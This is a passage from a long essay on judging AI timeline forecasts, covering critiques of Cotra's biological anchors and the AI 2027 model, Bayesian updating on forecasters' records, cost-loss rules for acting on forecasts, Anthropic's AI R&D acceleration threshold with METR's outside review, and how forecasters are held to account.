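Critics had doubted the inputs from the start. Davidson called the computation needed for AGI the "most subjective factor" in Cotra's model. In 2021 Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that the computation done by brains is no use for predicting when people will build AGI. He expected researchers to find new methods that would make the calculation irrelevant and would probably bring AGI sooner than Cotra's date. In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Karnofsky answered that Cotra had not assumed that existing methods would lead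 to AGI, and that her median could be useful even if developers reached AGI another way.

Alexander credits Cotra because no new method has yet replaced the approach she was measuring, but says Yudkowsky was right that 2050 was too late. *Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors* objects that this is too kind to Cotra, because averaging several poor guesses hides their faults. It compares her report to an economic forecast that includes a chance of the Second Coming and a chance that aliens will arrive with new technology. Their effects might cancel out, but a prime minister who read this would stop trusting the rest of the forecast. The comparison is unfair to the anchors based on the human brain, but it is true that a sensible average doesn't show that the method behind it is sound.

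The same post argues that a new method has appeared, since models now improve by using more computation on each answer. A commenter replied that this gave a boost of about two years but didn't change the long-run trend. Yudkowsky also had the easier task, because he predicted a direction and no date. Still, knowing the direction would have helped anyone planning in 2021.

The best defence of Cotra's method is that other people could correct it, as they couldn't with a hunch. She had written down each number and its source, so Crox could replace the wrong ones and run the calculation again. Doing this with Davidson's model doesn't even require programming, because anyone can change the inputs on the website described in Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*. But Crox's corrections came about five years after Cotra's report, and in the meantime people had been citing the date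 it forecast.

### The dispute over the AI 2027 model

Outside review was much faster for the timelines model published with *AI 2027* in April 2025. The model estimated when AI would outperform the best human programmers, partly by extending METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI can complete. By 19 June, a computational physicist who writes as titotal had gone through the code. *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (titotal, 2025) found fault with many parts of it. The review was feasible because the model was only about 300 lines long and its developers answered questions.

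The most important objection concerned a version of the model with faster-than-exponential growth, in which each doubling of task length took 10 percent less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes five months, ten doublings take 33 months instead of 50, and twenty take 44 months instead of 100. Any number of doublings takes less than 50 months in total, so the curve predicts infinite task length by month 50. The starting point also has little effect. An AI that began with tasks a thousand times shorter would need ten more doublings, but needing twenty instead of ten would delay it by only 11 months in this example. The forecast therefore depended heavily on the assumed shape of the curve, although it seemed to rest on METR's measurements.

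The developers had reasons to expect acceleration. For instance, an AI that can manage a one-year project may need few new skills for a two-year one. METR has since found that the length of tasks AI can complete is doubling faster than before, which supports some acceleration but not this particular curve.

*The practical value of flawed models* describes how its author tried out the model's code before reading titotal's critique. Changing the inputs exposed one doubtful assumption, a suspicious-looking curve, and the author set its probability to about zero. The author missed several other problems that titotal found, because finding them required reading the whole model.

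Eli Lifland, one of the developers, had released an updated version on 8 June, but titotal thought it fixed only some of the problems and left most of them. The developers called their model the least bad available and said that publishing it let others criticise and improve it. Some commenters thought a bad model could be worse than none, citing the economist Paul Samuelson's forecasts that the Soviet economy would overtake the American one. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* welcomed the substance of titotal's review but said that titotal sometimes demanded too close a match with past data.

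In December 2025 the developers replaced the model with a better one, but forecasting with it still required judgement. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* reports that by February 2026 Lifland's median date for the full automation of coding was in the early 2030s and Kokotajlo's was 2029, although both were using the new model.

titotal did this work unpaid and in spare time. Sarma and colleagues want funders to pay for such reviews of influential AI models, as they do in climate science, and want the reviewers to be independent of the companies whose future they are forecasting.

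### Five checks, in order

The first check is to find which inputs most affect the forecast date. A sensitivity analysis does this by changing one input at a time and recording how far the date moves. A reviewer can then compare each input's effect with the work that went into estimating it. Cotra spent the least time on algorithms, and that input turned out to matter more than spending or the price of computation.

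The next test is to vary the important inputs together, over a range that the forecaster would accept. If a forecast multiplies five numbers that are each wrong by a factor of two, the result will typically be wrong by a factor of about five if the errors are independent, and by a factor of 32 if they all push the result in the same direction. Alexander found that Cotra's smaller errors were in the same direction as the large one.

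The third test is a backtest, which can expose problems even when the model has no track record. Alexander's 2022 review describes one that Yudkowsky proposed. If better algorithms simply multiply computing power, and had multiplied it about 50-fold between 2006 and 2021, then the methods of 2006 with 50 times as much computing power should match the AI of 2021. This seemed absurd to Yudkowsky, who thought no amount of computing power would have made the old methods work that well.

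Paul Christiano, another AI researcher, offered some evidence from chess. Modern chess software could have won the 1995 computer championship with about a fiftieth of the winner's computing power. Software mattered far more for reaching the standard of 2015, because the old programs could hardly play that well on any computer, however powerful. Progress in algorithms therefore looks slower when measured by how little computing power new methods need to match an old result. Hernandez and Brown had measured it this way, so the chess comparison was an early hint of what was wrong with Cotra's figure.

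The fourth check is to look for a mechanism behind the curve. When there is no agreed mechanism, Armstrong and colleagues suggest imagining that history had gone a little differently and asking whether the pattern would have survived. The economist Robin Hanson dated the next great economic revolution from the intervals between earlier ones, such as farming and industry. Those intervals would have been quite different if Europe had had less coal, or if the ancient Greeks had started a slow industrial revolution. Moore's law does better, because it is hard to imagine a history in which industrial civilisation continued but computers didn't improve roughly exponentially, except perhaps one without free markets. The test relies on the reader's sense of what could have happened, so it is better at revealing assumptions than at refuting a model.

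Armstrong and colleagues also distinguish problems that can be solved with hard work and resources, whose timing people can often predict, from problems that need new ideas, such as the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had been trying to solve since the nineteenth century. They write that most forecasts based on Moore's law assume that hard work and faster computers are enough to produce AGI. If AGI needs new ideas on the scale of the Riemann hypothesis, any forecast of its date is much less reliable and should have a much wider range.

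Finally, a reader can ask what would have changed the forecaster's mind. Alexander mentions in his review "Platt's law", the joke that every forecast puts human-level AI thirty years away, and Cotra's first date was 32 or 33 years away. In 2022 she moved it to about 2040, and said this was mostly because she had thought and talked more about the subject, not because of events. That can be a good reason, but it makes it hard for others to tell whether the date came from the model or the model was adjusted to fit what informed people already believed.

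It is better for forecasters to say in advance what evidence would change their minds. Sarma and colleagues suggest that people who expect AGI late should reconsider if AI independently completes software projects lasting several weeks, or if it substantially automates more than half of AI research. Someone who expects AGI by 2030 could likewise say how little progress on those two measures by 2028 would make them choose a later date.

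## Deciding how much evidence to require before acting

Homeowners buy fire insurance without expecting a fire, because even a small chance of one can justify the premium. People who argue about AI forecasts often confuse how likely an event is with how likely it must be to justify preparing for it. Someone who says that AGI by 2035 is improbable may not disagree with someone who says that we should prepare for it.

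### How far a forecaster's word should move you

Suppose you give a prediction a 10 percent chance, and then a forecaster whose record you know says it will come true. You can use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, to calculate your new estimate. The size of the change depends on how much more often the forecaster says "yes" to things that happen than to things that don't.

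Imagine 1,000 predictions like this one, of which 100 will come true. The forecaster says "yes" to 60 percent of the true ones and 30 percent of the false ones, so they are twice as likely to say "yes" when a prediction is true. That makes 60 true predictions and 270 false ones. Of the 330 they endorse, 60 come true, or about 18 percent. The same sum is quicker in odds:

New odds = old odds × (chance of "yes" if true ÷ chance of "yes" if false)

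Odds of 1 to 9 become 2 to 9, which is again 18 percent.

A forecaster's hit rate has to be compared with the base rate, the share of plausible predictions that came true anyway, before it can be used to adjust the probability of a new prediction. Arb gave Asimov and Clarke hit rates of around 45 percent. Suppose the base rate was 30 percent for the things a well-read person might have predicted at the time. Each forecaster's ratio is then (45 ÷ 55) ÷ (30 ÷ 70), or about 1.9, and their endorsement would raise a prediction's probability from 10 percent to between 17 and 18 percent, rather than to 45 percent. Nobody knows the real base rate for the old futurists, so their ratios can't be calculated.

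Someone who says "yes" to everything has a likelihood ratio of 1, so their predictions should not change your estimate, however many successes they can list. A company head who has predicted fast progress every year has a ratio close to 1. A ratio measured on one-year questions should also be moved closer to 1 for forecasts about 2050, because the evidence that short-range skill carries over is weak.

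A second forecaster with the same ratio raises the probability from 18 to 31 percent if they reached their view independently. If both forecasters got their view from the same report, the second adds almost no evidence. AI forecasters often read one another's work, so agreement among ten of them is much weaker evidence than ten independent opinions would be.

### When an act is worth its price

Meteorologists have long used a simple rule for deciding when, say, a fruit grower should pay to protect an orchard from frost. If an act costs C and averts a loss of L, and the loss would otherwise happen with probability p, then the act pays on average when p × L is greater than C. In other words, it pays when:

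p > C ÷ L

Take an invented college that trains accountants. If AI takes over most of the work its graduates do within ten years, and the college hasn't prepared, it will lose $5 million. Suppose for now that each of these acts would avert the whole loss:

| Act | Cost | Probability needed | Pays at 10%? | Pays at 18%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review the course every year and change it in time | $50,000 | 1% | Yes | Yes |
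| Train staff to teach other subjects | $750,000 | 15% | No | Yes |
| Close the department | $2 million | 40% | No | No |

The forecaster's opinion affects only the middle decision, because the review was already worth doing and closing the department still isn't. Working out the threshold first, then checking whether plausible probabilities fall on both sides of it, can therefore save a lot of argument.

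If retraining the staff would avert only a third of the loss, the probability needed to justify it triples to 45 percent. This is easy to forget because a forecast of the event doesn't cover what the act would achieve. Sarma and colleagues think this is partly why officials have made so little use of forecasts, since officials who hear that something has a 20 percent chance still don't know whether a given policy would change it.

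The rule also leaves out the option of waiting. Suppose the probability rises to 45 percent, so that closing the department now for $2 million seems worthwhile. If the college will know the truth in a year, and closing will work just as well then, it should wait, because a 45 percent chance of paying $2 million is an expected cost of only $0.9 million. But if a year's delay means that closing averts only half the loss, the college faces a 45 percent chance of paying $2 million and losing another $2.5 million. That is an expected cost of just over $2 million, so waiting is no better than closing now. Much of the disagreement over AI policy is about which of these two cases applies.

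The rule becomes less reliable when p and L are themselves guesses, especially if they rise together. The college might think slow and fast AI progress are equally likely, with a 1 percent chance of losing $1 million if progress is slow and a 35 percent chance of losing $9 million if it is fast. The averages are still 18 percent and $5 million, so the rule rejects an act costing $1.2 million, which would require a 24 percent chance of loss. But the expected loss, calculated for each case and then averaged, is nearly $1.6 million, so the act is worth its cost.

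When L is very large, the rule hardly limits what people can justify. If a catastrophe would cost $100 trillion, the rule justifies spending $100 million to avert a one-in-a-million chance of it. Nobody can tell one in a million from one in a hundred million just by thinking about it, and in the survey of the public mentioned earlier, asking for odds instead of percentages lowered people's estimates of extinction risk about a millionfold. The wording of a question could therefore decide the policy. An opponent can also use the same reasoning against a precaution by claiming a tiny chance that the precaution itself leads to disaster.

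### Who has to prove what

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks some claims about AI start from a very low probability. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), he examines the claim that AI systems will improve themselves until, quite quickly, they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. This requires growth that keeps accelerating for a long time, which is rare. Thorstad therefore asks for correspondingly strong evidence and finds that the leading philosophical arguments don't provide it.

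He also gives reasons to expect the growth to slow. Good ideas get harder to find. For example, doubling the number of transistors on a chip took about 18 times as many researchers in recent years as in the early 1970s. One step that is hard to speed up can hold back all the others. Computing power has also grown exponentially for decades, while performance at tasks such as chess and weather forecasting has improved much more steadily.

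Under Bayes' rule, a forecaster's endorsement that is twice as likely if a claim is true as if it is false raises the claim's probability from 0.1 percent to only 0.2 percent. Reaching 50 percent takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of about a thousand, such as three independent arguments with a ratio of ten each. The weak point is the starting probability. Someone who describes the same future as "research speeds up once machines can do research" may start at 20 percent, and neither figure is based on a count of anything. Thorstad argues only against an intelligence explosion, so you could accept his whole argument and still expect AGI by 2040.

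Karnofsky addressed the starting figure in a 2021 post, *Forecasting Transformative AI: What's the Burden of Proof?* He put the chance of transformative AI at more than 10 percent by 2036 and about two thirds by 2100, and argued against presuming such a claim false. He relied partly on a report by Tom Davidson, who estimated the probability of AGI using only how long people had been trying to build it and how often comparably ambitious projects succeed. Davidson arrived at about 8 percent by 2036 and 20 percent by 2100. Karnofsky's estimates are higher and so need support from other evidence, but the gap is far smaller than a factor of a thousand.

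Karnofsky also pointed out that the present is already unusual. If the world economy grew by 2 percent a year for another 8,200 years, it would become about 10^70 times as large, and 10^70 is roughly the number of atoms in the galaxy. Growth this fast must therefore be a brief episode in history. This is a good reason not to treat the last two centuries as normal, but it isn't evidence that growth will explode rather than gradually slow, or that either will happen this century in particular.

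Karnofsky holds that a mediocre track record is enough to make the idea worth much more attention. Giving it that attention takes little effort, so C ÷ L is low and he is surely right. Thorstad's standard makes more sense for someone about to reorganise a career, a charity or a national budget around an intelligence explosion. The two would disagree much less if each said which action he had in mind.

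In *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy* (2024), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject estimates of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity. Insurers can estimate risk by counting past accidents, but there are no past cases like this one. Astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path from a theory, but nobody has such a theory of AI. That leaves personal judgement, and nobody can check whether a person is good at judging events that are rare and happen at most once. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a liberal government should not restrict what people do because of beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

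One reply is that a government implicitly assumes a probability even if it refuses to state one. If it declines to spend $100 million to avert a $100 billion loss, it is acting as though the chance of that loss were below 0.1 percent. This is correct, but it doesn't make the available estimates any better. When they range from far below 1 percent to well above 10 percent, an official can pick one to justify whatever they already wanted to do. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that help across the whole range, such as better defences against cyberattacks. Their objection also applies to confident claims that the probability is very low. It has less force against forecasts of measurable things, such as the length of task that AI can complete, and their point about liberty applies much more to bans than to research grants.

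Sarma and colleagues, writing for RAND, also want to stop arguing about exact probabilities. They compare AGI to a war over Taiwan, which defence planners prepare for without first agreeing on how likely it is. They want governments to plan for several AI futures, including ones where AGI arrives early, and to sort policies by how much they depend on timing. Technical expertise and the ability to test AI systems are useful whether AGI arrives in 2030 or 2050. Strict near-term safety rules make sense mainly if it arrives early, while a wait-and-see approach to jobs makes sense only if it arrives late.

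This approach is sensible, but it still needs some probabilities. Planners have to judge which scenarios are plausible and, with a limited budget, which of those to spend money on. The triggers that RAND proposes for reconsidering a plan are also easy to explain away once AI reaches them, because they commit nobody to anything. Sarma and colleagues don't want the triggers to work automatically, because AI has already passed one supposed milestone after another without much change in policy, and because the right response depends on circumstances that nobody can foresee. As a middle course, planners could commit in advance to meeting and publishing a decision by a deadline, while leaving open what they will decide.

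### The evidence dilemma

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which nearly a hundred experts wrote under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. If they act early on thin evidence, the measures may prove useless or unnecessary, but if they wait for better evidence, it may be too late to prevent the harm. The college faced the same choice, but it knew when it would have its answer.

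Rishi Bommasani and colleagues think, in *Advancing Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), that governments should base policy on evidence and do much more to produce it. Governments could encourage companies to test models before release, require them to disclose their safety practices, monitor harms after release, and protect outside researchers who look for flaws from legal threats.

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell warn that calls for "evidence-based" policy can be used to delay regulation, as tobacco companies did in the 1960s and oil companies did in the 1980s by demanding more evidence. A high standard of proof also leads regulators to neglect some risks more than others, because harms that are already common are easier to document than harms that are new or that only AI companies could detect. The paper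 lists 15 measures that governments could require to gather more evidence, such as registering the most powerful models and keeping records of incidents.

The history Casper and colleagues present is useful, but they chose cases in which the warnings were right. In 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s. They didn't, but fear of overpopulation helped justify India's mass sterilisation campaign of 1975 to 1977, which harmed its victims and was largely irreversible. A fair test would need a sample of past warnings chosen without regard to how they turned out, as would a fair assessment of futurists' track records.

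In practice, Casper and colleagues and Bommasani and colleagues recommend much the same first steps. Rules that produce information impose a small burden compared with the harm they might avert, so even a sceptic who thinks that harm unlikely can support them. The hard case is a harm that can't be decisively demonstrated until it happens. More reporting won't resolve that case, so governments will have to decide on the basis of a forecast.

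### One standard for hopes and fears

Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that AI "could cure most major diseases in the next 5–10 years". He also warned that we could lose control of AI systems, that terrorists could use them to make biological weapons, and that they could seriously disrupt the economy. These are all claims about what could happen, so a reader who wants probabilities for the risks should also want them for the cures.

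The same test applies to RAND. Sarma and colleagues recommend that support for AI research and infrastructure continue whatever one believes about timelines, while help for displaced workers can wait for observable effects on jobs. They therefore require evidence of harm before spending to address it, but require no forecast of the benefits. Their reason is that research programmes take years to mature and computing infrastructure takes a long time to buy and build. But they say that retraining schemes and better unemployment insurance take years too, so governments must put the necessary systems in place before the jobs disappear. This recommendation to prepare early treats benefits and harms more equally than the recommendation to wait.

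People who fear AI can be just as one-sided if they count its risks but ignore the deaths that delaying it could cause. If AI will one day prevent 10 million deaths a year, a six-week delay could lead to about 1.2 million deaths, and even a 10 percent chance of this amounts to some 115,000 expected deaths. If the delay lowers the risk of human extinction by one in 10,000, it saves 800,000 expected lives, counting only the 8 billion people alive today, and is well justified. If it lowers the risk by one in 100,000, it saves only 80,000, fewer than the expected deaths from waiting. These figures are invented and can't settle the question, but they show that the answer depends on a number nobody can estimate to within a factor of ten, and that leaving out either the deaths from delay or the reduction in risk decides the answer in advance.

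### Anthropic's threshold

In 2026, Anthropic had to settle on its own standard of evidence. Its safety policy sets a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, which *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains can be met in two ways. The first is a model that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is a doubling in the pace of progress, so that two years' worth happens in one. AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must look likely to lead to even greater acceleration. To meet this second condition, it is enough for Anthropic to "observe or expect" such a doubling.

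In its August risk report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. On 9 November, it judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably didn't meet the threshold. The next day, in a filing for its stock market listing, the company announced that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not what it had observed from current ones. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since the first is about a single model and the second about where the research is heading.

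There is a good case for acting on an expectation here, because by the time a faster trend shows up in test scores, the research behind it is already finished. Anthropic admitted in an earlier version of the filing that it had once noticed an acceleration only afterwards. If research is running at double speed and the evidence takes six months to arrive, a company that waits for it will make a year's worth of ordinary progress in the meantime.

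However, this expectation is a forecast, and it is hard to check. According to Zinner, Anthropic didn't say which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. If progress slows in 2027, outsiders won't be able to tell whether the forecast was wrong.

Outsiders do have METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which covers the acceleration up to October and followed eleven weeks of access to the company's data and staff. METR estimated that the pace of model improvement had roughly doubled, but this covers only well-specified tasks, and METR would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the main measure, a combined index of test scores, gave 1.9, with a 95 percent confidence interval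 from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the acceleration, which would put the pace without AI's help at about 1.2 times the old one.

In the passages that Zvi quotes, METR reports no sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress within the next 12 months, though its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more. This is some evidence against an early slowdown, but it falls far short of showing that growth will keep accelerating for years, which is what Thorstad doubts.

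In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which looked back at the August report, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. These judgements are consistent, because a pace can double without the present models being dangerous. METR calculated that figures in the private version of the report implied a factor of 1.97, according to Zinner, although most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking that the company had not yet crossed the threshold. Nobody can distinguish 1.97 from 2 with a confidence interval as wide as the one above, so a company that waits for clear evidence that it has crossed a threshold like this will nearly always act too late.

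Readers can't check most of this, because Anthropic had the right to redact METR's account and removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said that the details were commercially sensitive and might give competitors "a roadmap" for going faster. If he is right, publishing the evidence of the risk would increase the risk. But his company also has a great deal to lose from sharing its methods, and outsiders can't tell how much each concern influenced the decision.

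The public therefore has to rely on METR's word, and Bayes' rule applies to evaluators just as it does to forecasters. Several things make METR's report more likely to be right. METR took no payment from Anthropic, and it had criticised the company before. In May, METR (2026) judged that the previous risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion and relied on a staff survey that was weak evidence. Zvi adds that METR's team hadn't expected to find much acceleration. But Bot Mutiny notes that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that METR needs companies' goodwill for future access. A reader who had given the doubling a 30 percent chance, and who thinks METR is five times as likely to report it if it is real than if it isn't, should now give it about a 68 percent chance. Seeing the redacted evidence might justify a much larger change, in either direction.

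Neither the finding nor the filing determines what to do next. Under its policy, Anthropic plans to record critical AI development work, look for threats from human or AI insiders, and test its models' alignment more thoroughly. The policy also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but Anthropic says it can't commit to following them alone.

The most visible act so far is Anthropic's delay of its next frontier model. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company postponed the start of training by at least six weeks, to improve security and alignment, and moved more than 100 additional staff to safety work. Amodei considers six weeks substantial in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. But Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a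 month in October, before announcing that it had met the threshold, and that nobody outside the company saw the original schedule. The delay therefore can't show that the threshold changed the company's behaviour.

Others think a delay of this size is far too small. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. Amodei thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable. Both men expect AI to speed up AI research, so a better forecast of the pace probably wouldn't resolve their disagreement, which is about what a pause would achieve. Lifland thinks making superintelligent AI safe will take many years. Amodei believes developers can build it safely if they slow down, and worries that a pause would let authoritarian states build it first.

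The table below lists the evidence to ask for before different kinds of action. The more an action costs and the harder it is to undo, the less it should depend on a forecaster's word alone.

| Kind of action | Example | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Regular tests of AI systems, reports of incidents | A coherent argument that the event could happen within the period you are planning for |
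| Cheap, reversible preparation | A yearly review of a college course | A rough probability above C ÷ L, which may be only 1 or 2 percent |
| Preparation that takes years | Retraining schemes, unemployment insurance | A range of credible forecasts, some of which put the event before the preparation would be ready |
| Safeguards against a dangerous ability | Tighter security around a model | Tests that show the ability, or a measured trend approaching it, with an outside check |
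| A costly but temporary halt | Postponing a training run | The same, plus a reason to think that the extra time will reduce the risk |
| A costly act that nobody can undo | Closing a department | Effects that people can already observe, or a probability that stays above C ÷ L when critics change the inputs |

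## Holding forecasters to account

When a forecast fails, the people who acted on it often lose more than the forecaster. *Hope Against Hype* (Brown, 2003) describes how Icelanders lost money on deCODE, a company that planned to develop drugs by studying the nation's genes. The government pressed for citizens to be able to buy shares before the company's stock market listing, and many invested large sums. By late 2002 the shares had lost more than 90% of their original value. The drug company Amgen eventually bought the business for $415 million because its genetic research was very good, but deCODE had already gone bankrupt, so the early shareholders did not benefit.

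Brown and a colleague also talked to people with Parkinson's disease, who kept hearing about breakthroughs and never heard of them again. One suggested that researchers announce a treatment only in medical journals until it was 12 to 18 months from general use.

### "Only the timing was off"

In *Expert Political Judgment*, Tetlock examined how experts reacted when their predictions failed. They seldom said they had misunderstood their subject. Many said the prediction had nearly come true, that only the timing was off, or that an unforeseeable shock had intervened. Experts who had expected Quebec to leave Canada could point to the 1995 referendum, which the separatists lost by about one percentage point. Those who had expected the Soviet Communist Party to stay in power could say the hardliners' coup of August 1991 had almost worked. Others said they had made the right mistake, because overestimating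 an enemy is safer than underestimating one.

Some of these excuses are valid. The Quebec vote was close, and someone who had given secession a 50 percent chance had nothing to apologise for. But experts who had been right rarely said that they had nearly been wrong, so as a group they counted close calls only when doing so helped their case.

Tetlock had also asked some experts in advance how likely an event was if their own view was correct, and how likely it was if a rival view was correct. Suppose an expert is 75 percent sure of her view, and thinks an event is 80 percent likely if she is right and 20 percent likely if the rival view is right. If the event doesn't happen, her odds should fall from 3:1 to 3:4, which leaves her 43 percent sure. Experts who turned out to be wrong changed their minds much less than they should have, given their own estimates, and the hedgehogs, who explain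 most things with one big idea, changed theirs least.

In The Jerusalem Post's *The problem with punditry*, Tetlock sets out two theories about whether the public punishes pundits' mistakes. Either editors and producers weed out pundits with bad records, or they prefer people who cater to popular prejudices, so famous pundits may be less accurate than obscure ones. His data favoured the second theory. In WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game*, he said that hedgehogs would be over-represented among the people who made the most far-sighted predictions of the last 50 years, even though their average accuracy is worse, and he agreed that people tend to forget their failures.

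This is a correlation among political experts, and Tetlock did not follow individual careers to see what happened after a bad miss. Still, being wrong seems to do prominent forecasters little harm. Kurzweil, the best-known technology forecaster, fits the pattern. His date for longevity escape velocity slipped by 21 years over a 24-year period, and he was still lecturing on it at MIT in 2025.

### Promises that become requirements

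Sociologists of technology have an explanation for this, which is that a forecast can do most of its work before anyone checks it. The central claim of Van Lente (1993), in *Promising technology*, is that people turn promises into requirements. In outline:

1. Someone promises that a technology will solve an important problem.
2. The promise attracts money, staff and political support.
3. The supporters turn it into targets and deadlines.
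4. Rivals join in, because they can't risk being left behind if the promise comes true.
5. When results disappoint, the promoters revise the promise or move on to another.

One of Van Lente's examples is the race for high-definition television. After Japanese engineers developed a system, European governments and companies started their own programme in 1986 to avoid losing the market. They abandoned it in 1993, when American engineers had shown that digital television would be better. The forecast that people would watch high-definition television was correct, but Europe had spent years on a version that nobody uses.

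In *The sociology of expectations in science and technology*, the standard statement of this field, Borup, Brown and colleagues (2006) treat expectations as part of how people make a technology, because expectations attract investment, justify the work and settle who will do what. Nerlich (2017), in *Promises, promises, promises*, points out that sociologists here use "promise" to mean potential, whereas in everyday speech a promise is something a person has to keep. The difference matters for accountability, because people can't be blamed for breaking a promise that nobody made. It came up in an online argument about cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight. A sociologist attributed to the physicist David Keith a promise that this would be cheap and easy, and Keith replied that he wasn't sure what promise he was supposed to be making.

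Geels and Smit's *Failed technology futures* (2000) looks back at forecasts of how computers and telecommunications would change traffic. Such forecasts often assume that a new technology will replace an old one, for example that video calls will replace business trips. Brown cites the same mistake in medicine, where enthusiasts thought gene therapy would replace drugs. Geels and Smit argue that the move from sweeping promises to sober assessments is a normal part of developing a technology, because the early promises help get it started.

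If so, exaggeration is not just a vice of individual forecasters, and better grading won't remove it. Brown's example of how it can end is the attempt to transplant pig organs into people. In the 1990s a member of the British body that oversaw the research thought success was "just around the corner". Promoters had to sound more confident as the problems mounted, until the drug company Novartis withdrew its funding from the British firm Imutran almost overnight. By then researchers had used the expected benefits to justify very painful experiments on monkeys and baboons.

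Brown's examples look different twenty years later. Since 2022, surgeons have transplanted pig hearts and kidneys into several patients. Brown also reports that critics called the British government's 2003 plan for genetics too optimistic, partly because it suggested that regulators would license gene therapies within five to ten years. European regulators approved one in 2012, so the critics were too harsh about that date, though a patient waiting in 2003 may not have lived to benefit.

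The theory explains how promises attract support, but not how often they fail or how much exaggeration a good project needs. It rests mostly on case studies, and almost any outcome can be made to fit the cycle. Still, it gives a good reason not to rely on embarrassment as a penalty, because the money may arrive years before the forecast's target date.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

Moore's law shows that a forecast can help bring about what it predicts. *Establishing Moore's Law* (Mollick, 2006) describes how it became a self-fulfilling prophecy. Gordon Moore also had a commercial interest in the forecast. According to *Driving Semiconductor Innovation* (2020), he used it to sell chips and beat competitors, first at Fairchild and then at Intel, which he co-founded.

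Intel could keep to the schedule only if other companies developed the necessary materials and machines in time. A supplier was unlikely to spend years on a machine for smaller transistors unless it expected chipmakers to be ready to buy it. Moore and his associates therefore promoted the law throughout the industry and helped set up national and international roadmaps, so that companies could see what others would need and when.

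HPCwire reports that the last international semiconductor roadmap forecast that the traditional shrinking of transistors would stop being economical in 2021, but that Moore's law would continue by other means. Someone grading Moore should therefore credit him for organising the industry as well as for foresight, and should hesitate to extend the law to fields that have no such roadmap.

The AI race may have a similar effect. If American and Chinese developers each expect the other to build AGI by 2030, both have a reason to spend more, which makes an early date more likely. Warnings can also speed up development. Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued for years that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, yet Sam Altman wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI, by getting people interested in it, helping DeepMind find funding and influencing the decision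 to start OpenAI. These examples illustrate the problem even if Altman's ranking is wrong. But nobody can say how much of today's spending comes from forecasts and how much from customers paying for AI.

People also defend failed forecasts by saying that they were meant as warnings. In a 2026 editorial, Farooque complains that as writers like H. G. Wells took up technological forecasting, its purpose shifted from entertainment towards warning and advocacy "without accountability". The EU's Institute for Security Studies is more sympathetic. *What we got wrong*, a review of its own errors, says that having a forecast fail because policy changed is "perhaps the best way to be wrong".

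The defence that action prevented the disaster is fair if the forecaster said in advance what would happen with and without action. Suppose a forecaster gives a disaster a 40 percent chance if governments do nothing and 5 percent if they act, while a sceptic says 5 percent either way. If governments act and no disaster follows, both had given that result a 95 percent chance, so it doesn't help us choose between them. If governments do nothing and no disaster follows, the sceptic had given that result a 95 percent chance and the forecaster 60 percent, so the evidence favours the sceptic by about 1.6 to 1. A forecaster who publishes only the 40 percent figure can claim to have been right whatever happens.

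Sometimes we can compare places that acted on a warning with places that didn't. Companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars repairing software that might have failed when the year changed to 2000. Countries that had spent much less also had few failures, which suggests that some of the work was unnecessary. But these countries also relied less on computers and benefited from software that others had repaired.

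### Scorecards, ledgers and bets

People have tried several ways of making forecasters answer for their predictions:

| Device | Who chooses the predictions | Who grades them | Cost of a miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brooks's scorecard | Brooks | Brooks | Embarrassment |
| State of AI Report | Its authors | Its authors | Embarrassment |
| AI Forecast Ledger | The Ledger | The Ledger, with two AI models checking | Embarrassment, if anyone notices |
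| Public bet | Two people who disagree | The bettors or a judge | The stake |

Rodney Brooks has promised to review his 2018 predictions about self-driving cars, AI and space travel every January until 2050. He leaves the original wording in place. In the eighth review, *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026), he concluded that the predictions had held up pretty well but were "a little too optimistic" overall, though many readers had thought them pessimistic in 2018.

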